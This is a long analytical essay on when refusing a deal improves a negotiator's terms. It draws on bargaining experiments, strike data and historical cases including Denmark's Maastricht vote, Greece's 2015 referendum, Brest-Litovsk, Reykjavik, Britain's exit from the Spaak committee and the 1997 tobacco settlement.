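Agreement bias can lead people to sign a deal that is worse than their fallback. Suppose a seller has another offer of £100 and the buyer can get the same item elsewhere for £95. Any price between them leaves both worse off than no deal. At £97, for example, the seller loses £3 and the buyer £2. Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson (2014), in *Avoiding the Agreement Trap*, gave people a property negotiation like this, where the best outcome was no deal. Teams of two or three were significantly more likely than individuals to walk away.

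Mertes and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Tuncel and colleagues in which even experienced negotiators often preferred an economically inferior agreement to an impasse. They were attracted to agreement and also wanted to avoid an impasse, so making an impasse look less like a failure would address only part of the problem. Similarly, in a survey that Schweinsberg and colleagues cite, respondents ranked avoiding an impasse as the second most important sign of a successful negotiation, after attempting to compromise.

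Training may strengthen this habit. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched more than 175 negotiation exercises from a leading collection and found 3,055 uses of words that suggest agreement, against 232 that suggest an impasse. In one popular exercise, the two sides share $18 million if they agree, but if they reach an impasse, the buyer loses $12.5 million and the seller loses six months. Refusing would be a mistake there, and students who practise on such cases get little experience of situations where refusing is reasonable.

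Governments and companies usually negotiate in teams, which may help them resist the pressure to agree. But a team whose superiors expect a signed agreement could be under more pressure than a student negotiating alone.

### Do people refuse in order to be seen refusing?

Responders in the ultimatum game reject unfair offers even when nobody will learn of it. To test whether reputation also motivates refusals, experimenters had responders meet a new proposer in each of ten rounds. In one condition, proposers knew nothing about a responder's past, while in the other they could see which offers the responder had rejected, so a costly refusal might bring better offers later.

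About four fifths of the responders set a higher minimum when proposers could see their record. The same people played in both conditions, so a dislike of unfair offers can't explain the change. They understood the main idea of the reputation models without instruction in game theory. However, these proposers had an exact record of earlier refusals in the same game. A trade negotiator who turned down a tariff offer three years ago can't count on the next government knowing what the offer was.

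The case is harder when both sides can pretend to be stubborn. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested a simple form of Abreu and Gul's war of attrition. Two people each named a demand once, and if the demands clashed, they could only hold out or give in. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, let people change their demands and, in some sessions, leave the negotiation.

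In one experiment, 392 subjects in Oslo and Copenhagen took turns proposing how to split a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. If everyone were known to be flexible, the first proposer should get 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53% of the sum. In some sessions, a quarter of each person's opponents were computer programs that always demanded 70% and never accepted less. The subjects knew this but couldn't tell whether a given opponent was a program.

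Without an outside option, 45% of the subjects also opened with a demand for 70%. When either side could leave and take a third of the sum, only 13% made that demand. A third is more than the 30% that the programs offered, so this is the drop in bluffing that Compte and Jehiel had predicted.

Copying also makes a stubborn demand harder to believe. With a quarter of opponents being programs and 45% of people copying them, someone who saw an opening demand for 70% should have put the chance of facing a program at

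0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45),

or about 43%. When only 13% of people made that demand, the chance was 72%.

The outside option had less effect when there were no programs. About one person in ten demanded more than two thirds of the sum, whether or not the parties could leave. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people had no shared idea of what a stubborn opponent would demand, so they had no one to copy. This weakens the case for bluffing in most real negotiations, because the bluffer needs the other side to believe in a certain kind of stubborn party and to recognise its demand.

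Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10 to 13% of their subjects behaved stubbornly. They kept making greedy demands in later games, although their opponents routinely turned them down. In sessions with no programs and no outside option, half of those who opened with a greedy demand and were still bargaining in the third round made another.

Outside options brought quicker agreements but did not leave people better off overall. Responders left at once in 16 to 18% of the matches between two people, mostly after greedy demands. Some left with a third of the sum rather than accept a larger share that they thought was unfair. In the theory, outside options are threats that flexible parties rarely have to carry out against each other. These subjects carried them out often enough to cancel the gain from less bluffing.

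### Do people draw the right conclusion from a refusal?

All the reputation models assume that the other side revises its beliefs correctly. *Unveiling the Failure of Positive Selection* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2024) tested this with a two-round version of Board and Pycia's model. A seller names a price, and the buyer can accept it, leave for an outside option, or refuse and wait for another price.

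Suppose a buyer values a good at 40, 70 or 100 and can get a gain of 10 elsewhere. If she refuses the first price but stays, the seller should first rule out a value of 40, because no later price would have made waiting worthwhile for a buyer with that value. The same reasoning then rules out 70 and finally 100, so by this argument nobody should wait by choice.

The model also includes a small chance that an outside event forces a buyer into the second round. If no buyer chooses to wait, only these events lead to a second round, so the seller should return to their initial belief.

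In the experiment, buyers refused about 42% of the first offers and waited. Only about 37% of the sellers' beliefs after a refusal fitted even the first step of the reasoning. About 25% fitted the second and 7% the third. Sellers who reached the third step should have kept their original belief, but so would sellers who had never thought about the refusal. The prices they charged next suggest that more than half of the 7% had not thought about it. On average, the sellers earned much less than the theory predicts.

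This is a demanding test, because the sellers had to reason about buyers who were themselves reasoning about the seller. People may still learn from a plain refusal. In the ultimatum experiment, responders expected proposers to understand a record of rejected offers, which takes only one step of reasoning. But if a party refuses in order to convey something subtler, such as "I stayed, so I must value this more than you thought", most counterparts will probably miss it. Chang and colleagues also note that two rounds are too few to show how such mistakes affect longer negotiations.

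### What strikes add

Laboratory subjects negotiate over small sums for about an hour, mostly on their own behalf. They also seldom face a range of acceptable terms as narrow as in ordinary business. Schweinsberg and colleagues report that this range is 72 to 100% wide in some common exercises but only around 5% in car purchases, where a small misjudgement of the other side's limit can end the talks. Strikes show what happens when people refuse terms with their wages at stake.

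David Card and Craig Olson studied some 2,000 American strikes from 1881 to 1886 in a paper published in 1995. In most cases, workers either won a clear wage increase or went back at the old wage, so refusing was a gamble for them. This pattern looks like a war of attrition, in which one side finally gives in, rather than a process in which both sides move towards the middle.

A century later, long strikes went with lower wages. Sheena McConnell found in 1989 that wages in American union contracts were about 3% lower for every 100 days of strike before the settlement. This is what we would expect if, as in Muthoo's wage dispute, the union learns from a long strike that the firm cannot afford more.

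Firms with little money would have paid low wages in any case, and the strike showed which firms they were, so McConnell's figure does not mean that holding out for another 100 days cost a union 3%. A union that accepted the low wage at the start would have avoided the strike, but would also have accepted that wage from firms that could pay more. The pattern is not universal, since Card found no clear relation between wages and strikes in Canadian contracts.

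A 30-day strike costs workers about 8% of a year's pay. To recover that over a three-year contract, they need wages about 2.7% higher than the employer's last offer, ignoring strike pay and discounting. After a 100-day strike, they need wages 9% higher. Workers therefore need a larger raise to break even after a longer strike, but in McConnell's data longer strikes ended with lower wages.

Recent American strikes seem to have gained even less. Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers reported in 2024 that strikes have not, on average, raised strikers' earnings since unions weakened in the 1980s. One possible reason is that employers have become more willing to replace strikers. Another is that many unions now strike to prevent cuts. If a strike stopped a 5% pay cut, the workers' pay would not rise, but they would still have gained by refusing. Comparing them with similar workers elsewhere would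 not reveal this gain unless those workers had faced the same cut.

Studies of strikers also leave out workers who got a better offer because their employer feared a strike. As with Milgrom and Roberts's price wars, the threat may have the most effect where nobody has to carry it out. Strikers can therefore lose on average even if the ability to strike raises wages.

Most of this evidence covers only how a dispute ended, but Card's 1988 study of repeated negotiations also looked at the next contract. A short strike made another strike more likely the next time, while a long one made it less likely. The first result fits the impasse experiments, in which one breakdown tends to lead to another. The second could mean that the long strike settled which side was stronger, or that neither side could afford to repeat it. A next round without a strike is not necessarily better for the workers, because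 they may have stopped asking for much.

### Governments with more challengers waiting

Reputation should matter most to a party that expects many similar demands, as governments facing separatists often do. If a government gives autonomy to one region, others may ask for the same. Political scientist Barbara Walter found in 2006 that governments were less likely to make concessions to a separatist group when the country had more ethnic groups that could make demands later, and when the land at stake in those future disputes was more valuable. Governments that refused the first challenge were also less likely to face another.

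Both results fit Kreps and Wilson's model, in which the firm fights early because it has many markets left to defend. The first result is better evidence for the model than the second. It shows that governments behave as though reputation matters, and a government doesn't choose how many other groups its country has in response to a particular demand. The second result could have a different cause, because a strong army makes it easier for a government to refuse and would discourage other groups even if they had never heard of the refusal.

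Scholars of international politics dispute whether such reputations form between states. Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996 that leaders explain an adversary's behaviour by its character when they dislike what it did, and by its circumstances when they like it. On his account, a state can gain a reputation for resolve with an adversary by standing firm, but rarely gets a reputation for weakness by backing down. If he is right, accepting poor terms once does less harm than people fear. Daryl Press went further in 2005. He studied crises that included Nazi Germany's confrontations with Britain and France, and concluded that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests behind it at the time, and pay little attention to whether the other side kept its word in the past.

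Later statistical work gives more support to the view that reputation matters. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that countries that had backed down in one dispute were more likely to face challenges afterwards. Press could answer that weak countries are more likely both to back down and to be challenged. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tried to allow for this with measures of power and interest, but such measures can't capture everything an opponent knows about a country's weakness.

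Walter and Press disagree less than they seem to, because their cases differ in how closely one dispute resembles the next. Separatist groups in the same country all want territory or autonomy from the same government. A state that gave way over a distant island has shown little about how it would respond to an attack on its capital. A firm that refuses a clause in one supply contract, and will meet the same clause in fifty others, is closer to Walter's governments. If the firm is refusing terms in a single negotiation with no obvious successor, it is closer to Press's states, and the other side will probably judge it by the losses it can bear now.

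## What followed when governments refused treaty terms?

Treaty negotiations leave fuller records than most strikes or business deals. For some famous refusals, historians can compare the rejected terms with the later ones and examine what changed in between.

### Denmark's No to Maastricht

The Maastricht Treaty turned the European Community into the European Union and set out plans for a single currency. Danish voters rejected it on 2 June 1992 by 50.7% to 49.3%, although all but two parties in parliament had recommended a Yes vote (Krunke, *From Maastricht to Edinburgh*, 2005).

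Denmark could tolerate having no treaty, because it would remain in the Community under the existing rules. The other eleven governments wanted the treaty and could not have it without Denmark. A British minister told Parliament that the treaty would enter into force only after every signatory had ratified it (Hansard, 1992).

The foreign ministers met in Oslo two days after the vote. The Ministère des Affaires étrangères' *Conclusions de la réunion extraordinaire des ministres des Affaires étrangères des Douze* (1992) records that they ruled out any renegotiation of the text, agreed to continue ratifying it on schedule and left Denmark the option of joining.

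Danish politicians then had to work out what would change the result. Three parties drafted a list of exceptions, and seven of the eight parties in parliament adopted it in October. One of the three was Socialistisk Folkeparti, the largest party to have opposed the treaty. The vote had been so close that winning over a few of that party's supporters would be enough. Two days before the governments reached agreement at Edinburgh in December, the British prime minister said that the treaty could not change but there were ways to meet the Danes' difficulties (John Major Archive, *Mr Major's Comments on the European Union*, 1992).

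The decision of the European Council (1992), the meeting of the member states' leaders, covered four subjects:

| Subject | Under the Maastricht Treaty | After Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Single currency | Denmark could choose to stay out | Denmark stays out |
| Defence | Denmark did not have to join the Western European Union, a defence alliance | Denmark also takes no part in EU decisions with defence implications |
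| Citizenship | Nationals of member states become Union citizens | The same, with a statement that this does not replace national citizenship |
| Justice and police | Governments cooperate, and a transfer of powers to the Community needs unanimity | The same, with a note that Denmark would need a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum |

Denmark had also wanted countries that joined later to have similar flexibility, but the other governments insisted that new members accept the treaty in full. They gave up little by granting Denmark's four exceptions, since Denmark had offered not to block closer cooperation among them.

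Some newspapers and academics called the agreement a trick to make Danes vote twice on the same text. Krunke partly disagrees, because the exceptions closely matched what Socialistisk Folkeparti had campaigned for before the first vote. British ministers told Parliament that the decision was a binding international agreement (Hansard, 1992) but did not alter the obligations of those who ratified the treaty (Hansard, *Maastricht Treaty*). The Danish foreign minister, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, said Denmark had "got everything we wanted" (The Independent, *The Edinburgh Summit*). He still had to persuade Danish voters, who approved the treaty in May 1993 with 56.7% in favour.

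Denmark's gain over what a Yes in 1992 would have given it was modest. The treaty already let Denmark stay out of the single currency. The defence exception was new, but because of it Denmark had to declare that it could not take part when the other members agreed on ways to evacuate European citizens from danger zones, according to European Sources Online. Danish voters gave up the exception in 2022. The statement on citizenship had a wider effect because the 1997 Amsterdam Treaty applied it to all members, according to University College Dublin's *Why Denmark is voting on its defence relationship with the EU*.

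Ireland later followed the same sequence twice, with the Nice Treaty in 2001 and 2002 and the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and 2009. Atikcan (2015), in *The puzzle of double referendums in the European Union*, interviewed 38 Danish and Irish campaigners. She found that each government obtained reassurances on the subjects that had worried voters, and the Yes campaign then stressed the risks of a second No. The Independent reported that Ellemann-Jensen had warned at Edinburgh that after another No there would be no room for Denmark as an ordinary member. Voters approved the treaties in all three second referendums.

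Atikcan notes that a rejection by a large state such as France can halt a treaty, at least temporarily, whereas small states hold a second referendum. Denmark could therefore use its veto to obtain clarifications, but not to reopen the text. The other governments had reason to expect that Danish voters would not reject the treaty again once doing so might mean losing their place in the Community.

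### Greece's No to its creditors

In June 2015, Greece's creditors offered about €15.5 billion over five months in return for spending cuts, tax rises and pension reforms. They wanted Greece to raise pensioners' health contributions from 4% to 6% on average and to start phasing out a pension supplement immediately for the top 20% of recipients, according to Bruegel, a think tank. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum for 5 July and urged voters to reject the terms to strengthen Greece's bargaining position, as Tully (2015) reported. About 61% voted No.

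Greece's fallback was getting worse by the day. Its banks had closed on 29 June after the European Central Bank stopped increasing emergency support for them, and its loan programme expired the next day. The other euro countries did not need a deal with Greece to keep their currency. Katoikos' *Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras’ address concerning the referendum* reproduces a statement in which their finance ministers declared that the authorities would do whatever was necessary to keep the euro area stable. A Greek exit would still have cost these countries money, since they had lent to Greece, but they thought they could withstand it.

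Two days after the vote, Tsipras agreed to request a new loan programme with strict conditions, according to Europa.ba. The detailed Greek proposal of 9 July accepted the creditors' budget surplus targets in full and did not mention debt relief, according to Navigator Consulting's line-by-line comparison of the two texts. Over the following weekend, a draft summit statement threatened Greece with a "temporary time-out" from the euro unless it passed a set of laws within three days. In *The Eurozone tells Greece*, Smith (2015) described the choice as being a vassal or an outcast.

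The leaders dropped that threat from the final agreement of 13 July, but Greece had to accept several harsher terms:

- **Timing:** Greece had until 15 July to raise VAT and cut pensions by law, before talks on the loan could begin.
- **Budget:** it had to introduce automatic spending cuts that would apply if it missed its surplus targets, according to Chan (2015).
- **State assets:** it had to place assets in a fund meant to raise €50 billion, partly to repay the loans.
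- **Debt:** the creditors would consider longer repayment periods but refused to reduce the face value, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The agreement regarding Greece at the Euro Summit* explains.

The Atlantic Council's *The Greek Debt Crisis* judged that the agreement demanded "even harsher austerity" than the voters had rejected. Yanis Varoufakis, who had resigned as finance minister after the referendum, added hostile comments to the official text in *The Euro-Summit ‘Agreement’ annotated by Yanis Varoufakis* (2015). He took the leaders' call for Greece to rebuild trust to mean new austerity for the weakest Greeks.

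The later terms were not worse in every respect. The new programme offered up to €86 billion over three years, and in August the creditors lowered the surplus targets because the economy had weakened. The June offer would have run out in November, and Greece would then have needed another loan. If it had accepted that offer, it might have faced many of the same demands by winter, though with open banks and less mistrust. The refusal therefore probably harmed Greece less than a comparison of the June and July terms suggests, but there is little sign that Greece gained anything from it.

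### Does a tough home audience strengthen a negotiator?

Tsipras was relying on an old idea. Like the union leaders in Schelling's example, governments often stir up opinion at home before a negotiation so that they can no longer make concessions. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam generalized this idea. He calls the set of agreements that a negotiator could get approved at home a win-set. A smaller win-set can bring better terms, but it also makes a breakdown more likely.

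Suppose two governments can share a gain of 100 by agreeing. The first government's parliament will approve any deal that gives it at least 30, and the second's will approve any deal that gives it at least 20. The first government's share can be anything from 30 to 80, with a midpoint of 55. If its parliament insists on at least 50, the range narrows to 50 to 80 and the midpoint rises to 65. If its parliament insists on at least 85, no agreement is possible.

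American negotiators used this argument when they warned Panama that any new canal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. Britain and Argentina showed the danger before the Falklands War, when one government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. There is also some evidence for the benefit. Meunier and her co-authors credit many of the European Union's successes in trade talks with the United States to the institutions that bind its negotiators.

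Greece got worse terms after its referendum, although Putnam expected a debtor government with a weak position at home to get better terms from its creditors than one with a secure position. His framework, in which people who vote on an agreement choose between that agreement and none, helps explain why. The referendum showed that Greek voters disliked the June terms, but Bruegel noted that polls had consistently shown that a large majority wanted to keep the euro. The creditors could infer that Greeks would accept much harsher terms if the alternative was leaving the euro.

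Several creditor countries' parliaments had to approve a new loan, so their governments could also claim that domestic politics limited what they could concede. The referendum also made it harder to believe that Tsipras could carry out an agreement. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government wants to keep an agreement but cannot get approval at home. The creditors reduced that risk by demanding that Greece pass the first laws before talks began.

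The Danish government was in a stronger position than Tsipras because its constitution prevented it from ratifying after the No vote. It could also show the other governments a list of exceptions that seven parties supported, which gave those governments good reason to believe that granting the exceptions would produce a Yes. Tsipras had no similar terms to offer that would satisfy both his voters and the creditors, and his government signed despite the No vote.

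### Trotsky leaves Brest-Litovsk

After taking power in November 1917, the Bolsheviks agreed to a truce with Germany and its allies and began peace talks at Brest-Litovsk. Germany wanted Russia to give up Poland, Lithuania and part of Latvia, much of which German troops already held. Leon Trotsky, the chief Russian negotiator, drew out the talks to give European workers time to take in the Russian Revolution, as he explained in a text reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Brest-Litovsk Treaty*. He hoped they would start their own revolutions, and he doubted that an exhausted Germany would attack again.

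On 10 February 1918 Trotsky announced "no war – no peace", meaning that Russia would stop fighting but would not sign a peace treaty. This alternative to signing depended entirely on how Germany responded. The Russian army was disintegrating, as History Today's *The Treaty of Brest-Litovsk* notes, so it could not stop a German advance.

Germany wanted peace in the east because it needed soldiers for the western front and food for its population. But it had alternatives to a treaty with Russia. The day before Trotsky's announcement, the Central Powers had signed a separate peace with a Ukrainian government that promised them grain. Germany could also take by force the land that Trotsky refused to sign away.

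The German army attacked on 18 February. About 70,000 men advanced almost unopposed and threatened Petrograd, then the Russian capital, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Brest-Litovsk*. Germany sent harsher terms within days, and on 23 February Lenin urged his colleagues to accept them. The terms had worsened as the Russian army failed to respond to orders, according to an introduction to his speech in *Lenin on the Need to Accept Brest-Litovsk Peace Terms*. Russia signed on 3 March and lost eighteen provinces and almost 30% of its pre-war population. The lost territory included Finland, Estonia and Ukraine as well as the lands already in dispute.

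Historians generally attribute the harsher terms to Russia's military weakness. The war encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes Trotsky's exit as a moral and rhetorical victory that ended in disaster. The exit won Trotsky some sympathy but did not stop the German army. Prince Max of Baden, who became German chancellor later that year, complained that Trotsky had emerged as a martyr for self-determination and the Germans as oppressors of small nations.

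Roads to the Great War (2016) notes that Germany's defeat in November annulled the treaty and that the Bolsheviks recovered much of the territory. This doesn't vindicate Trotsky's refusal, because defeat would have annulled a milder treaty as well. He had expected revolution to weaken Germany, and it did, but about nine months too late to help in the negotiations. In the meantime, Germany occupied far more land than the February terms would have given it.

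### Reagan refuses at Reykjavik

In October 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met President Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik and proposed that their countries halve their long-range nuclear forces and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, the United States would have to confine research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, to the laboratory for ten years. Gorbachev insisted on a single package, and Reagan refused, writing in his diary, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell" (quoted in Klein).

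Without an agreement, Reagan could keep both his missiles and SDI, and the American economy could bear the cost of the arms race more easily than the Soviet one. But he also had reasons to want a treaty. Protesters in the United States and western Europe were demanding disarmament, and a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran broke a few weeks later. Gorbachev could not negotiate this with anyone else, because only the United States could withdraw the American missiles in Europe that threatened Soviet territory.

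The refusal did not change Gorbachev's position immediately. Two days after the summit, he told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that he would accept "only the package", according to minutes published by the National Security Archive. But at the end of February 1987, he offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* notes that he later agreed to scrap the new Oka missile as well, although it was one of the Soviet military's most advanced weapons. The treaty that he and Reagan signed in December 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but did not limit SDI.

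Supporters of Reagan's approach credit his firmness. In an oral history, his arms control adviser Edward Rowny said that by the time of Reykjavik "six years of firmness and patience" were beginning to produce results. Gorbachev did drop the condition Reagan had refused, in early 1987. But Reagan had also refused to trade away SDI at their first summit in 1985, so his firmness alone cannot explain the timing. Gorbachev may have needed to see Reagan turn down a very large offer at Reykjavik before he believed that no offer would work, but he still took four months after that to drop the condition.

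Gorbachev was also under pressure to cut military spending, whatever Reagan did, and the Soviet view of SDI was changing. In Moscow that February, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued that the Soviet Union could counter a missile shield cheaply and should not let it hold up disarmament. If Soviet leaders had come to fear SDI less, they would have had reason to drop their condition even if they thought Reagan might eventually give way.

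Domestic constraints may explain some of the delay. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, the Politburo had approved Gorbachev's negotiating points before the summit, so he probably could not go beyond them in Reykjavik without a new decision in Moscow. His small "win-set", Putnam's term for the range of agreements acceptable at home, contributed to the breakdown without winning him better terms.

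Part of the concession also reversed a recent Soviet demand. Reagan complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), which he signed after the summit, that the Soviets had taken "a major step backward" by linking every area of arms control. When a party drops a condition it had added, it concedes less than a comparison with its toughest position suggests.

Reagan's refusal was probably necessary to get a treaty without limits on SDI, since Gorbachev would have had no reason to drop a condition that the United States had accepted. It is less certain that the refusal caused him to drop it. The refusal also delayed a treaty to reduce the two countries' long-range weapons, which they did not sign until 1991, and the United States never built the shield Reagan had envisioned.

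### Britain leaves the Spaak committee

In 1955 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set up a committee under the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, to plan a common market. Britain sent a trade official, Russell Bretherton, to the early meetings. The British government decided in October to take no further part, and Bretherton went home in November.

Britain objected to a customs union, in which members would charge the same tariffs on goods from outside. *The position adopted by the United Kingdom*, published by the European integration research centre CVCE, explains that the government wanted to set its own tariffs and keep its trade preferences with the Commonwealth. It also feared that a common market might lead to a political federation. Britain's alternative to joining looked good because it could continue to trade on its existing terms.

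British ministers also thought the Spaak Committee had little chance of success and did not much want it to succeed, according to CVCE's *The Spaak Committee* (1997). They still recognised a dilemma, which Gowland, Turner and Wright describe in *Agonizing reappraisal, 1956–72*. A common market without Britain threatened the country's influence in Europe, but the project's collapse threatened to divide the western alliance.

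The six finished their report in April 1956 and signed the Treaty of Rome in March 1957. Britain proposed a looser free trade area that would include them, but France ended those talks in 1958. In 1963 and again in 1967, President Charles de Gaulle vetoed Britain's applications to join the Community. Britain joined in 1973, after the six had agreed on a common farm policy and a budget financed partly by duties on imports. Because it imported much of its food from outside the Community and had a small farming sector, it paid in much more than it got back. It spent years negotiating a rebate, which it won in 1984.

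Britain gave up a vote on these rules when it left in 1955, while they were still being negotiated. By 1973 the rules were already in place, and changing them required the consent of countries that benefited from them. This is the clearest of the five cases in which a party lost influence because the others could go on without it.

Historians disagree about whether Britain was wrong to walk out. Stephen George, Anne Deighton and John Young, among others, say it missed a chance. Capannoli disputes this in *Nessuna occasione mancata* ("No missed opportunity"), arguing that they focus too much on what Britain gave up and too little on why the decision made sense at the time. Britain did not want a customs union at all, so it had not walked out to get a better version of one. If it had stayed, it might have persuaded the six to adopt a looser arrangement, or they might have gone on without it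 a year later. Its ministers misjudged how likely the six were to succeed, and that error would have harmed Britain even if their reasons for disliking a customs union were sound.

### How far to trust five cases

Denmark and the United States got better terms after refusing, and the other side in each negotiation could not get what it wanted without them. Greece, Russia and Britain faced counterparts who could go ahead without their consent, and none of the three improved its terms by refusing. These outcomes fit the argument that a refusal works better when the refuser is hard to replace, and the documents support it. The treaty gave Denmark a veto, while the other euro countries announced before the Greek vote that they were ready to manage without an agreement.

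But a pattern in five cases is weak evidence. If two of the five refusers succeed, two picked at random have a 1 in 10 chance of being the successes. If someone tries five unrelated explanations, each of which singles out two refusers, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fit perfectly. A historian who already knows the outcomes can also adjust the categories to fit them. Denmark would look more replaceable if the eleven had signed a separate treaty, and Greece would look less replaceable if the creditors had backed down for fear of damaging the euro.

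The five cases are also well known because of how they ended, and nobody can observe what would have followed an acceptance. But they differ in how much else could have caused the change. The new Greek agreement came only eight days after the referendum, and Russia signed three weeks after Trotsky left the talks, so it is fairly safe to conclude that refusing weakened both countries' bargaining positions. The missile treaty came fourteen months after Reykjavik, which allows more time for other causes.

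The harm from refusing is easier to establish than the benefit. An army can advance or a bank can close within days, but a party that refuses in order to build a better alternative or change its opponent's mind may need months or years. By then, any improvement in its terms will have several other possible explanations.

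## What followed when reformers refused a half-measure?

Denmark's refusal mattered because the Maastricht Treaty could not take effect without Danish ratification. Campaigners for a new law rarely have such a veto. Withholding their support from a half-measure matters only if legislators want that support. When the US tobacco industry offered large concessions in 1997, members of Congress wanted the approval of health groups, but the groups could not agree whether to give it.

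### The tobacco proposal of June 1997

By 1997, 41 states had sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also issued rules in 1996 to stop companies from selling and advertising cigarettes to minors. In April 1997 a federal court upheld the FDA's authority over tobacco, but not its limits on advertising. Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Proposed Tobacco Agreement*, credited the rules and the ruling with pushing the companies to negotiate.

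On 20 June a group of state attorneys general announced a proposed national settlement (Redhead and Burrows, 2008, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*). Tobacco companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept FDA regulation and give up outdoor advertising. They would also pay fines of up to $2 billion a year if underage smoking did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten.

In return, the settlement would have ended the states' lawsuits and all class actions, in which many smokers sue together. Individuals could still have sued, but not for punitive damages over past conduct. The settlement would also have capped the damages the industry paid each year at 33% of its annual contribution, or about $5 billion once that contribution reached $15 billion.

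Under the settlement, the FDA would have had to hold trial-like hearings before ordering companies to remove a harmful ingredient, and wait twelve years before proposing to eliminate nicotine. Critics writing in Multinational Monitor objected that these conditions weakened powers the agency already had. Much of the settlement required changes to federal law, so only Congress could put it into effect.

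### The split among health advocates

Matthew Myers, a lawyer at the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, had taken part in the negotiations. Two months later the center (1997) published its case for a strengthened version of the deal. It acknowledged that advocates might gain leverage by waiting if several states won their lawsuits, but said they would lose leverage if those states lost or settled. It argued that even victories would bring mostly money, because courts were unlikely to order public health measures. The center also doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive programme without the agreement.

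The opponents fell into two camps, according to Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001). Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, led those who saw the deal as an industry ploy and preferred to keep fighting in the states. Former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop and former FDA head David Kessler wanted a federal law, but on much tougher terms.

In February 1998 Koop and Kessler released a letter signed by 20 health groups opposing any legal protection for the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Groups Unite on Tobacco Deal* (1998) reported that five of the signatories, including Myers's organisation, had also written separately that they might accept limited protection in a strong enough bill. By then even these five had rejected the June terms as they stood.

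### How the Senate bill failed

Senator John McCain's bill to carry out the settlement would have cost the tobacco companies at least $516 billion over 25 years, 40% more than they had agreed to pay. It also gave them less legal protection. The version that left committee did not ban class actions and only capped damages at $6.5 billion a year, according to CancerNetwork's *Senate Bill Prompts Tobacco to Withdraw From Settlement*. In April 1998 the head of R.J. Reynolds announced that his company would oppose the bill, and the other large companies also withdrew their support.

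In May the Senate voted 61 to 37 to keep alive an amendment that would remove the remaining protection. *Statement by Public Citizen President Joan Claybrook on the Senate Vote* (Claybrook, 1998) called this "a major victory for public health" that cleared the way for tough legislation, but the bill died less than four weeks later.

On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate and bring the bill to a vote, three fewer than the rules required. Oncology News International's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* (1998) reports that the industry had spent $40 million on advertisements attacking the bill as an unfair tax. Congress could pass a law without the companies' consent, so advocates had some reason to think they didn't need it. But 41 senators can block a bill, and the companies had a good chance of winning the support of that many.

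The companies then resumed negotiations with the states. In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, worth about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four had already settled for $40 billion. Together the states got about two thirds of the sum proposed in 1997, but the companies also got much less in return, because they remained exposed to class actions and other private lawsuits.

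The public health rules shrank much more than the payments. The new agreement restricted some advertising, but it did not require retailers to hold licences or companies to disclose ingredients. It also set no penalties for missing targets on youth smoking and gave the FDA no role.

The states could spend the settlement money as they liked. Twombly (2004), in *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost To Curb Cigarette Use*, reports that they spent 24% of their 2003 payments on health programmes and 36% on filling budget gaps. Thirteen states had borrowed against future payments, which gave them a financial interest in the tobacco companies doing well. Still, the companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack to pay for programmes under the agreement, and by 2004 smoking among young people was at a 27-year low.

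Meanwhile, the FDA lost its authority over tobacco. An appeals court ruled against the agency in August 1998, two months after McCain's bill failed, and the Supreme Court did the same in March 2000. Congress did not grant that authority until 2009, in a law that grew out of a compromise between health groups and Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company.

### Was the refusal a mistake?

Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, argued in his book *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) that the movement's leaders "blew the opportunity of a lifetime". According to Publishers Weekly, he concluded that they dealt the "killing blows" to McCain's bill. He thought compromising took more courage than continuing to fight. Even Glantz told Multinational Monitor (1998) that the dispute over legal protection had been very divisive.

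In *Smoke in their eyes*, a review of the book, Shatenstein complains that Pertschuk gives too little attention to Myers's part in the split. In April 1997 Myers secretly met the heads of two tobacco companies without consulting his allies, many of whom felt betrayed and would not follow him afterwards. If Shatenstein is right, the way the offer came about may have hurt its chances as much as its terms did.

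The order of events also weakens Pertschuk's argument. R.J. Reynolds turned against the bill in April, while it still capped damages, so the May vote cannot have driven the company away. The bill's rising cost probably mattered too. Koop and Kessler had asked for a price increase of $1.50 a pack, and McCain's bill provided for $1.10. Advocates who wanted a federal law but kept raising its cost to the industry may have done as much to lose the industry's support as those who wanted no deal.

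Glantz (2012), in *Effort to push through a "global settlement" to end state litigation*, says the 1997 deal would have prevented a federal court from finding that the tobacco companies were racketeers, researchers from getting an archive of 80 million pages of industry documents, and smokers in Florida from bringing a series of lawsuits that they were winning more often than not. He also considers the 2009 law better than the deal's FDA provisions. Givel and Glantz (2004), in *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, found that advocates had since achieved many of the deal's other policies, and several that went beyond it.

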